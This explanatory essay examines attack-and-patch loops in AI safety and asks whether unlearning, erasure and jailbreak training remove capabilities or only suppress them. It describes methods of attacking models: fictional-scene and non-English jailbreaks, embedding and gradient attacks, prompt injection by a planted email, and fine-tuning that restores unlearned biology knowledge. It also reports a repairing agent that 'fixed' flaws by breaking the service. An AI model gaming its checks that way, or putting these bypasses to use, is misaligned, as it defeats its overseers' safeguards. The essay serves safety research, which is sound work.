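# Attack-and-patch loops in AI safety, and whether they remove a capability or only hide it

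## What an attack-and-patch loop is

An attack-and-patch loop is a procedure for making an AI system safer by alternating two steps. Someone looks for an attack that brings out behaviour the developer does not want, and the developer then changes the system so that the attack no longer works. Microsoft and OpenAI run such loops on the models they release, and academic researchers run them on image classifiers, image generators and open language models.

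Suppose a developer does not want its chatbot to explain how to build a bomb. A tester asks outright and gets an explanation. The developer writes several hundred similar questions, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the chatbot on the pairs. The chatbot now refuses when asked outright, so the tester asks for a scene in a novel where an experienced bomb-maker teaches an apprentice. The chatbot writes the scene and includes the instructions. The developer adds requests for fictional scenes to the training examples, and the tester tries asking in Welsh. The loop continues until the tester has no new attacks to try or the developer has no time for more patches.

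A bypass is any input or any change to the model that brings out the behaviour the defence is meant to prevent. A patch is the change the developer makes in response, which can be more training, a direct edit to the model, a filter in front of it, or a fix to ordinary program code. A round is one attack step and the patch step that follows it.

### The general procedure

The bomb example leaves out a step. After each patch, the developer must also check the system's utility, or how well it still does its intended job, because a chatbot that refuses every request can't be bypassed but is useless. In the full procedure, the developer attacks the system, patches it and checks its utility, repeating these steps and eventually stopping.

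*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automated all of this for language models. In each round, three attack programs try to draw unsafe answers out of the current model, and the successful attacks become training material. An AI agent then tests combinations of attack data and training methods, first in small pilot runs and later at full scale. A candidate model must pass two tests to replace the current one. Attacks must succeed less often than before on a held-back set of requests, and the candidate's scores for following instructions and for complying with harmless requests must stay within a small tolerance of the original model's. The safest candidate that passes both tests becomes the target of the next round. If none passes, the loop ends and keeps the current model. All four models in the experiment reached that point quickly: one after a single accepted round, two after two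 rounds, and one after three.

A gate of this kind detects only the losses that its tests measure. The gate had no condition on scientific reasoning, and one of the four models, Ministral, passed even though its score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 71.2% to 66.2% in the one run that Zheng and colleagues report.

Where the patch is a code fix, the utility check guards against a cruder problem, in which the patch stops an attack only by breaking the program. An attack on a program that no longer runs will fail, and a careless count would score this as a defence. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) set an attacking AI agent and a repairing AI agent to work on a pharmacy management program with ten flaws, and compared them with agents that cooperated instead of competing. In the cooperative system, the share of flaws that the repairing agent "fixed" only by breaking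 the service reached 60%, while in the competitive loop it stayed at zero.

Stopping rules vary considerably. The code-repair loop in *RvB* ends when neither agent produces anything new, a repair run crashes, the number of flaws has not changed for three rounds, or five rounds have passed. Some of these conditions depend on the state of the defence, while the five-round limit is a budget.

### Some terms from machine learning

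The programs in question are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. A network's weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, and a large language model has billions of them. Everything the model learns comes from setting these numbers during training. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and by how much. The list of these slopes, one per weight, is called the gradient. The computer then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process many times. Most patches to a model's weights are fine-tuning, which is a further, shorter round of training on a finished model with a smaller set of examples.

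Attackers can use the gradient too. An attacker can hold the weights fixed, calculate how the output depends on the input, and adjust the input step by step towards the forbidden output. This is awkward with text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount. But a language model first converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, which can be changed by any amount. An attacker who can feed in embeddings directly may find one that works but corresponds to no word in any language. The search space, the set of bypasses an attacker can try, is therefore much larger for embeddings than for text, and larger still for an attacker who can change the weights.

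An attacker's access to a model determines what it can search. With white-box access, the attacker can read the weights and compute gradients, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model can. With black-box access, it can only send inputs and see outputs, as a paying customer does. Some attackers have access between these two levels. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working. The paper describes the attacker's access as black-box, with a limited number of queries, but the attacker often also receives the probabilities that the defending model gave to each piece of its output, and sometimes a full record of what that model did.

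The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour. Publications calculate it differently. In one of their experiments, Wallace and colleagues count a test case as broken if at least one attack on it succeeds, whereas OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's plain-language account of the same project, averages over all attempts. These methods can give very different results, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. For example, a bypass with a 1% chance of working on each independent try has about a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred tries.

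A failure rate also depends on who made the attacks. An in-loop attacker is one whose successful attacks the developer used to make the patches. An independent attacker is built or trained afresh against the finished system, and its attacks played no part in the patches. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, the kind that a user types into the chat. GPT-Red also supplied attacks for that model's training, so this is a failure rate against an in-loop attacker. The experiments in *ReSI* come closer to comparing the two kinds of attacker. After patching, the Ministral model failed against 2.6% of attacks from the collection that had supplied the training requests, down from 85%. It failed against 27.7% of attacks from X-Teaming, down from 100%. X-Teaming adapts its attacks over several turns of conversation, and the loop had never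 used it. It was the harder test even before patching, which accounts for some of the difference, but the first result alone would still make the model seem about ten times safer than the X-Teaming result suggests.

### Where such loops run

The oldest of these loops in machine learning is the adversarial training of classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, such as photos into cats and dogs. The attacker is an algorithm inside the training run with white-box access. It uses the gradient to search for pixel changes, too small for a person to notice, that make the classifier give the wrong label. The patch is an ordinary training step on the altered picture with its correct label, so a round can take a fraction of a second, and a training run contains many thousands of rounds. The loop stops when the training schedule ends.

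Unlearning aims to remove specific knowledge from a trained language model, such as the text of a copyrighted novel or laboratory methods for growing a dangerous virus. Here the attackers are mostly researchers. They search for reworded questions, embeddings, or small changes to the weights that recover the knowledge, since a little fine-tuning on related text may bring it back. Unlearning becomes a loop when the developer simulates these attacks during the unlearning run and adjusts the weights to resist them. The developer stops after a set number of steps or once the simulated attacks no longer recover the answers.

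Concept erasure is the image-generator equivalent of unlearning in language models. The developer changes the generator's weights so that it no longer produces certain content, often nudity or the style of a living painter. An optimisation program then searches for prompts or embeddings that still produce that content, and the developer targets those in the next round of erasure. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the search finds none, or earlier if the generator's other images start to get worse.

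Jailbreak defence comes closest to the bomb example. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human tester with a second language model, fine-tuned from the same base model as the target and given about 1,700 hand-written hostile prompts to start from. In each round, this attacker writes new prompts resembling the ones that worked last time. The target answers them, and two scoring models rate every answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The attacker then trains on the prompts that drew unsafe answers, and the target trains on its own answers that scored well on both measures. The cycle repeats until the target withstands this attacker. After four rounds, the rate of unsafe answers to hostile test prompts had fallen by up to 84.7%, and the safety scores had roughly levelled off.

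A patch can leave the model's weights unchanged. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues had their repairing agent write new rules for a filter around a chatbot. After each update, they ran harmless questions through the filter to check whether it had started blocking too much. That loop reached a defence success rate of 45%, so more than half of the attacks still succeeded.

Companies can build the loop into their release process through red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix cycle" for a family of small language models, in which the company assembled safety data, fine-tuned the models, ran benchmarks, passed the best candidates to its red team, and turned the team's findings into new data. The testers tried direct requests, simple encodings, publicly known jailbreaks, and multi-turn conversations, all in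 English for the first models. The cycle ended when Microsoft chose a model to release. Harmful answers fell by 75% on average, measured on prompts the red team had used. The red team was an in-loop attacker because its findings were used to make the patches, although Microsoft calls it independent and it worked apart from the people doing the training.

The scale of this work has grown. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on data-centre chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, single methods that unlock many forbidden requests, according to its safety documentation for GPT-5.6. With a later model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also re-ran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they had not started working again.

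After release, the loop has no natural end. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop for a web browser with a built-in AI agent. In one example, OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks the automated attacker had found, and shipped it to all users. OpenAI says it has an advantage over real attackers because it has white-box access and can see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot. It also concedes that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and speaks of making attacks harder.

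### Penetrate and patch

The mathematical form of the loop comes from early adversarial training, which Wallace and colleagues trace to work on small image classifiers by Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) and Madry and colleagues (2017). This form is called min-max because the attacker picks the change to the input that makes the model's error as large as possible, and training adjusts the weights to make this largest error as small as possible.

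The practice is much older in software engineering, where engineers call it "penetrate and patch" and have argued over it since the 1970s. In *Computer Security*, Schell (1979) drew on his experience as a US Air Force officer on "tiger teams", which had orders to break into supposedly secure military computers. The teams got in every time, usually within hours or days. When Honeywell corrected all the flaws that one team had reported in its Multics system, the team broke in again through a hole that the corrections had opened. Schell observed that new testers tend to find new holes even after earlier testers have found all they could. He argued that holes come from honest mistakes in difficult design work, and that repairs can introduce more because they are the same kind of work. The designer has to find every hole because an attacker needs only one, but testing every possible program would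 take longer than the sun will last. Schell wanted designers to make the machine's security depend on a small core of code that they could mathematically prove correct.

Later critics made the same case against commercial software. In *Testing for security during development*, McGraw (1997) argued for abandoning penetrate-and-patch and analysing programs while engineers were still writing them. The security specialist Marcus Ranum listed the practice among the six dumbest ideas in computer security, reasoning that if it worked, the bugs should be running out by now. Errata Security's *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008) replied that they would run out if the industry stopped writing new code, and that ten years of work on Windows 98 alone would have left it without holes. The post added that a good tester who guesses a password asks for a better password policy as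 well as a new password. The second point is stronger. Schell's Multics story counts against the first, because the repair in that case was itself the new code.

AI developers have adopted the practice with some knowledge of this history. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, recommends break-fix cycles because nobody can guarantee safety, and warns that a fix may introduce new risks. Schell worried less about the break-ins than about what would happen once they stopped, because someone could then plausibly call a computer secure on the grounds that the tiger team had failed. He warned that "the absence of demonstrated compromise is absolutely not a demonstration of security." In modern loops, the attacks routinely stop working, sometimes after two or three rounds.

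## Removal, suppression and displacement

Suppose a language model was trained on thousands of papers about a virus and can answer questions about which animals carry it, which receptor it attaches to, and how long it survives on steel. The developer doesn't want the public to get these answers, so it runs an attack-and-patch loop in which the attackers write questions in English. After ten rounds, none of their questions gets a correct answer.

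A model that no longer answers questions about a virus after being patched may have lost the facts. The capability has been removed if restoring it takes about as much work as teaching it to a model that never had it. Anyone who wanted the answers would then have to collect papers about the virus and train the model on them for as long as a model new to the subject would need.

Suppression means that the capability is still in the model but ordinary use no longer brings it out. If the facts are still in the weights, a little fine-tuning on a few of the papers, or even on unrelated text, may bring back the answers to all the questions.

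Displacement is suppression that leaves the capability reachable by routes outside the in-loop attacker's search space. Here the attackers wrote only in English, so the model might still answer in Hindi. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) reports such a gap in a Llama model. Before unlearning, the model got 71% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology right in English. After unlearning, it got 3% right in English, mainly because it rarely gave an answer, and 37% right in Hindi.

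More rounds with the same attackers won't help if the capability has been displaced to inputs they don't try. If the attackers write only in English, another round may find and close an English bypass they had missed, but further rounds won't close bypasses that work only in Hindi.

Real models can also fall between suppression and removal. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a middle level, where the knowledge inside the model is weaker but not entirely gone. A definition based on how long relearning takes allows for this, since relearning can take half as long as learning from scratch, or a hundredth as long.

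### Three standards for removal

The most common standard compares the unlearned model with one trained from scratch on the same data, minus the papers about the virus. It grew out of privacy law. People in the EU can demand that a company delete their data, and retraining a model for each request would be very expensive, so researchers looked for cheaper ways to reach the same result. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note that the field calls retraining the "gold standard", and argue that it guarantees less than people assume. The developer has to decide which papers to leave out. If the developer drops only the papers that name the virus, the retrained model may still get many answers right by generalising from papers on its close relatives, so an unlearned model could match it perfectly and still answer the attackers' questions. If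 the developer drops all of virology, the model loses much that it should keep.

The standard also doesn't specify what has to match. Matching weights prove little about deletion, because different data can produce the same weights. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed that a developer can edit a training log, replacing each batch that contains the deleted item with examples that would have moved the weights almost identically. The developer could then claim that the unchanged model never saw the item. They concluded that only an audit of the procedure can establish deletion. This matters less for the virus, since models with the same weights give the same answers whatever data they were trained on.

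Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model can behave almost identically to one that never learned a capability and still retain that capability. They trained a small language model on English and Korean text, and another of the same design on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically and the bilingual model appeared to have lost its Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean text for 500 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights), the formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs, was about as slow as the English-only model. The formerly bilingual model's advantage must therefore have come from what remained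 in its weights.

Lee and colleagues could run this comparison because their models were small enough to train several times. For a commercial model, there is usually no retrained version to compare against. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) adds that outsiders may be unable to audit the comparison model even if the developer says it exists.

A second standard is whether an answer can be read from the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing a question. Researchers test this by training a small separate classifier, called a probe, on the activations. If no probe of a given kind can do better than guessing, the activations are "guarded" against that class of classifiers, but other kinds may still succeed. The usual probes are linear, meaning that they only add up the activations with different weightings, so they miss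 information stored in a more complicated form. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows this in a very small network whose output for one feature had fallen to zero. The network outputs zero whenever its internal score for the feature is below a threshold. Training had pushed the score below that threshold, but the score still rose and fell with the feature, and stronger probes could still find information about it. Restoring a single number from an earlier version of the network partly exposed the feature again. The paper does not claim that large language models work this way.

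*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests an image classifier that has unlearned a category, using the network's own later layers instead of a separate probe. The method copies the original classifier's internal features for that category into a middle layer of the unlearned classifier and checks whether the output is that category again. If it is, the later layers can still use those features. This doesn't show that the unlearned classifier would ever produce the features itself, since they came from the original.

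The third standard, used in the definition of removal above, is whether recovering a capability takes as much work as learning it from nothing. This directly concerns how much work an attacker would have to do, but it requires a baseline. If the virus facts come back after 200 steps of fine-tuning, that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many steps a model new to the subject would need. The measurement also reflects only the best recovery method anyone has tried, and some defences make fine-tuning slower without removing anything.

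In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) created a baseline for real ignorance by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats. The filtered models still did poorly on questions about the subject after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. Fine-tuning usually undoes safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps. The gap is a rough measure of how much harder it is to teach a model a missing capability than to restore a suppressed one, at least for models of this size.

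### Deeb and Roger's retraining test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test that doesn't need a never-exposed model for every comparison. Suppose the developer has unlearned 100 facts about the virus, and knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others. An attacker fine-tunes the model on 80 of the facts, then asks it about the other 20. If unlearning removed those 20, the fine-tuning can't bring them back, because the 80 don't reveal them. If unlearning only blocked access, fine-tuning on the 80 may lift the block on all 100, since the developer applied the same unlearning to every fact. If the model answers questions about the 20 correctly at well above the rate of guessing, the answers must have been in its weights.

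The test approximates an exact definition. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether a laboratory first isolated the virus in 1961 or 1962. Call the true answer Y, the weights after the original training θ, and the weights after unlearning U(θ). Unlearning has fully removed the fact if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If history had gone differently and the answer were 1962, the unlearned weights would be no different, apart from the ordinary randomness of training. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so accuracy on the held-back facts stands in for it.

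Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Three of their fact sets covered things the model had learned in pretraining, its main training on a large body of text: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from unrelated subjects, and questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity with near-duplicates removed. The fourth set consisted of invented people and birth years, which they taught the model by fine-tuning. In each case, the attacker retrained the model on 628 facts, and the model then answered questions on another 157. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for testing, to make sure that the methods blocked facts and not just one style of question.

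They tested three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the unwanted facts while maintaining its performance on other text. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disrupts the activations that unwanted text produces. The third trains the model on wrong answers. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on other material fell by at most 5%.

For the facts from pretraining, the attack recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, whichever method was used. Guessing among four options already scores 25%, so the figure slightly overstates the recovery. If the original model scored 70%, for instance, 88% of that would be about 62%, which is four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score. Even so, the methods were far from removing the facts. Deeb and Roger also strengthened RMU until accuracy on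 other material had dropped to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the years of historical events.

RMU again left most of the invented birthdays recoverable, but with the other two methods the attack recovered less than 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31% after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them overstate how well unlearning works. The result also depended on clean data. The attack had seemed to recover these facts too when an earlier version of the list included some names twice with different birthdays.

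This test can prove that a model still has the knowledge, but not that the knowledge is gone. If unlearning blocked each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might leave the others blocked. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by training a model to withhold some people's birthdays while still giving those of others. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining brought it back to 83%. The test also doesn't work for skills. Nobody can divide coding ability into independent pieces, so retraining on one part would teach the rest.

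Other experiments recovered unlearned knowledge with less help. Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned their unlearned models on general web text, which an attacker can get without knowing any biology. Zephyr's accuracy on biology questions, which unlearning had cut from 65% to 7%, returned to 65%. In most cases 100 training steps were enough. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, left the weights unchanged and added a sentence to each question telling the model to focus on certain words in it. Averaged over six unlearning methods, this recovered between 31% and 54% of the forgotten answers, depending on the subject. They chose the words with the original model's help and tried several combinations for each question, so some of the correct multiple-choice answers may have been lucky guesses, and a real attacker would do worse.

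*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) suggests why such small hints work. Researchers asked an unlearned model for an author's full name and supplied the opening words of the reply. The model completed the sentence with the correct name about nine times in ten. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the usual form of the answer and left the name itself largely intact.

### Avoidance and destruction in image generators

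Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction for image generators in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, while the text prompt steers the result. Suppose a developer erases the concept "church". In what they call guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer steers the model towards churches, though the model may still be able to draw one. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers the model towards churches, but the model has become unlikely to produce one and draws something similar instead.

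They tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten kinds of object and three painters' styles, and used four kinds of probe. (These are tests of the whole model, unlike the small classifiers above.)

- Input search looks for text or embeddings that bring the concept back. One technique, textual inversion, optimises a new embedding for it, and another, UnlearnDiffAtk, searches for adversarial prompts.
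- Visual context gives the erased model part of a picture to finish. This can be a photograph with a hole in it, or an image that the original model has taken through the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps.
- Added noise disturbs the picture after every step, so that the process may wander back to the concept.
- Tracing follows what the model draws in place of the concept as the erasure gets stronger.

The table gives results for four of the methods. UCE edits the layers that connect the text to the image. RECE and STEREO use attack-and-patch loops. RECE repeatedly calculates embeddings that would regenerate the concept and erases those too, while STEREO searches for adversarial prompts before its final erasure. Gradient ascent trains the model directly to make the concept less likely. Each figure is the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept or, in the last column,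 the unrelated concept in the prompt.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Finishing an image after 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

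All four methods seem to work with ordinary prompts. Textual inversion shows that UCE mostly avoids the concept rather than removing it. RECE looks safe when tested only with UnlearnDiffAtk. STEREO holds up against both input searches but often finishes a picture that the original model began. That last test makes the concept easier to recover, since the original model may already have drawn the outline of a church. Gradient ascent resists nearly every test but also does badly on unrelated concepts, a trade-off that Lu and colleagues found across the methods.

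Tracing broadly supported the distinction. As erasure by gradient ascent got stronger, the model came to produce a consistent substitute, while two of the avoidance methods produced a variety of unrelated images. The categories don't fit every case, however. Added noise sometimes brought churches back from the gradient ascent and STEREO models after both input searches had failed. None of the four probes measures how fast the model would relearn the concept from new pictures, so even "destruction" in this sense doesn't show removal.

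### Three meanings of "converged"

Developers often stop a loop because it has "converged", a word with at least three meanings. In ordinary machine learning, as Thudi and colleagues put it, training has converged when further steps barely reduce the error. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model had converged in this sense, because its outputs nearly matched the ones it was copying, yet it still relearned Korean quickly.

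In-loop convergence means the in-loop attacker has stopped finding bypasses. GPT-Red had nearly reached this point with its direct prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol. Convergence can happen because no bypasses remain, because the remaining ones lie outside the attacker's search space, or because the attacker isn't good enough to find those inside it.

Convergence in the third sense means that independent attackers also find nothing. This is much better evidence, but its strength depends on who attacked and what they could change. RECE nearly meets this standard if UnlearnDiffAtk is the only independent attacker, but falls far short if textual inversion is also tried. Even a model that resists every prompt may regain the capability through fine-tuning. Convergence in this sense is therefore evidence of removal only if some of the attackers retrain the weights and need about as much training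 to produce the capability as they would with a model that never had it.

Any one or two of the three can hold without the rest. The weights may stop changing while attacks still succeed, because the model has learned all it can from the existing training examples. An in-loop attacker may also find no successful attacks while the weights are still changing, for instance because the developer is still training the model to be more helpful.

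### When suppression is enough

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require removal. If the developer offers the virus model only through a website, outsiders have only black-box access. The developer can filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious use, and patch the model again when an attack gets through. Suppression is enough in this case if it holds against everything an outsider might type, which is a demanding condition because an outsider could type the questions in Hindi. If the company also lets customers fine-tune the model through its interface, suppression must withstand fine-tuning too. The law may require more than safety does. Bogen and colleagues argue that where a statute calls for the removal of training data, a method that only suppresses outputs would probably not comply.

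Dangerous knowledge has to be removed, not just suppressed, in a model with open weights, because the developer can't recall the copies and anyone can fine-tune them. Users may undo suppression by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, and found that it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Their filtered models learned nothing about biological threats from the same training.

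Removal still leaves an attacker with options. The longest fine-tuning attacks on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and someone with that equipment could easily run them for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, and note that the dataset and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The same weakness can be useful with a hosted model, because the company could attach a library of virology papers for vetted researchers and withhold it from everyone else.

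Filtering the training data may not remove some kinds of behaviour. It worked for facts about biology, which come from a small share of the training documents. But O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, and found that the filtering did not consistently make them harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. They suspect that general tendencies, such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, don't depend on precise knowledge, so a model can acquire them without training on the worst examples. A developer who releases the weights may be able only to suppress these tendencies.

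## The argument that a loop should end in removal

A developer who has to remove dangerous knowledge from an open-weight model might hope that running an attack-and-patch loop for long enough will do it. Errata Security's defence of penetrate-and-patch relied on the same idea, that every round uses up one of the attacker's options, so the options should eventually run out.

The argument needs four premises:

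1. Each patch permanently closes the bypass that prompted it.
2. No patch opens a new bypass.
3. The system starts with a finite number of bypasses.
4. The in-loop attacker can try everything an outside attacker could try, and finds a bypass whenever one exists.

Suppose the system starts with N bypasses. Each round closes at least one and opens none, so after at most N rounds the in-loop attacker finds nothing. The attacker would have found any remaining bypass, so none remains.

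Closing every bypass amounts to removal only if the bypasses include every fine-tuning run that restores the capability with less training than it would take to teach it from scratch. If they include only prompts, the result is very strong suppression.

Even a finite number of bypasses can be too many to patch one at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. To make a noticeable difference, each patch has to cover many bypasses that the attacker never tried.

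### What happens when a premise fails

If closed bypasses reopen, the developer can end up fixing the same weaknesses again and again. OpenAI checked for this by re-running old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra.

The loop can still end if patches open new bypasses, as Honeywell's corrections to Multics did. If ten patches close ten bypasses and open three, the total still falls, but if they open ten or more, the loop may go on indefinitely.

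If there are always more bypasses to find, the loop also continues until the money or time runs out. The system may still become safer, because the remaining bypasses may be rarer or harder to find, but the attack success rate may never reach zero.

If the in-loop attacker can't find every bypass, the loop still ends, but some bypasses remain outside the attacker's search space or undiscovered inside it. This failure is the hardest to notice because the loop's records look the same as they would after a complete success. In the other cases, the developer keeps seeing successful attacks, at least if someone re-runs the old ones.

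### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) described a loop simple enough that most of the argument can be proved. The loop is meant to make gender unreadable from word embeddings, to stop programs from using it when they process text, for example when sorting job applications. Word embeddings carry a lot of information about gender, even for words with no gender by definition, such as the names of professions.

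The attacker is a linear classifier. If the embedding is x and the list of weights is w, it calculates the weighted sum of the numbers in x, written w·x, and compares this total with a threshold. Training finds the w that best separates male-leaning from female-leaning words. The patch then deletes the part of every embedding that this classifier reads. If w is scaled to length 1, the patched embedding is

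x′ = x − (w·x)w

or, in matrix form, x′ = Px with P = I − wwᵀ, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. For example, let x = (5, 10) and w = (0.6, 0.8). The classifier's total is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, and subtracting 11 times w from x leaves (−1.6, 1.2). The total for this new vector is 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × 1.2 = 0. Every other word now also scores zero, so the classifier can't tell them apart.

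A new linear classifier can often still do better than chance on the patched embeddings, because several directions carry some information about gender. The loop therefore trains another classifier, projects out its direction too, and repeats until no linear classifier works. The method is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), after the nullspace of a classifier, the set of vectors it scores as zero.

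Bypasses stay closed because each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones. Suppose the second classifier starts with all its weights at zero and learns by gradient descent on a convex error measure (one with no false minima). Each training step then adds some multiple of a training example to the weights. After the first projection, all the examples are at right angles to the first direction, w₁. Any sum of such vectors is also at right angles to w₁, so the second direction, w₂, must be too. The two patches combine into

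P₂P₁ = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ

which is the same in either order. The second patch therefore can't restore anything that the first deleted. In practice Ravfogel and colleagues calculate the combined projection directly from all the directions found so far, which keeps the earlier ones closed even when training doesn't meet these conditions.

The patches also create no new linear attacks. Applying a linear classifier v to a patched embedding Px gives v·(Px), which equals (Pv)·x, the result of applying another linear classifier, Pv, to the original embedding x.

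The number of rounds is also limited, even though there are infinitely many linear classifiers. The rank of the data is the number of independent directions in which the embeddings extend, and it can't exceed the number of entries in each embedding. With two groups of words, each round lowers the rank by one. If the rank starts at r, the loop must end within r rounds, because by then every embedding would be all zeros. A loop that went that far would have erased everything else as well. A single round does limited damage. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that it changes the distance between two words by no more than the difference between their scores on the deleted direction, so two words that lean equally towards male stay exactly as far apart as before.

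"Null It Out" tested iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, using the 7,500 most male-leaning words, the 7,500 most female-leaning, and 7,500 neutral ones. Before the loop, a linear classifier told male-leaning from female-leaning words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, accuracy was 49.3%, no better than chance. The automated attacker also found much better directions to delete than people did. Ten rounds of INLP reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while projecting out ten directions that researchers had picked by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she", reduced it only to 80.7%.

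A small neural network trained on the same patched embeddings still identified gender with 85.0% accuracy. This could happen if, for example, male-leaning words sat at both ends of a line and female-leaning words in the middle. A linear classifier couldn't separate the two groups because it can only apply a single threshold along the line, but a neural network could learn to separate them by their distance from the middle.

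INLP therefore satisfies the first three premises, but its attacker uses only linear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues include this limit in their definition of success, which is guardedness against a chosen class of classifiers. After 35 rounds, linear classifiers could no longer predict gender from the GloVe embeddings, but small neural networks still could.

The guarded class can be smaller than it seems. Ravfogel and colleagues also tried another type of nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, and it did no better than chance. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) repeated the experiment in *Shielded Representations*, and a classifier of the same type reached 94.4% after INLP. Different settings could explain the gap, in which case the earlier attack failed because of how it was set up.

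When INLP protects a deployed classifier, the projection is also a separate step, applied after the network produces the embeddings. Anyone who has the weights can skip this step and read gender from the original embeddings.

### Damage to a classifier already in use

The proof that a projection gives linear attackers nothing new applies to attackers who train their own classifiers. But a classifier already in use keeps its old weights when the patch changes its inputs, so it may begin to rely on the attribute the patch was supposed to delete.

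*Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows how removing a concept can make a classifier depend on it. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the first describing a person's profession and the second their gender, and a classifier predicts profession from the first number alone. The loop trains a second classifier to read gender. If profession and gender are correlated in the data, this second classifier will often give some weight to profession, even when gender alone would let it get every example right, because the extra information moves the hardest examples further from the threshold. Suppose its direction is (0.6, 0.8). When the loop projects out that direction, the first number becomes 0.64 times the profession score minus 0.48 times the gender score, so the profession classifier, which had ignored gender, now depends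 on it.

Kumar and colleagues saw this in an experiment with artificial sentences. They trained a classifier that detected number words such as "fifteen" and ignored sentence length, the attribute that INLP was supposed to remove. In the data for INLP, the labels for number words and length agreed in 80% of cases. By the time the classifier's accuracy began to fall, a common signal to stop, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. Further rounds reduced its accuracy to 50%. They kept the classifier's weights fixed in these tests, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues retrain the last layer on the patched embeddings, which may repair some of the damage.

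### An in-loop attacker at chance

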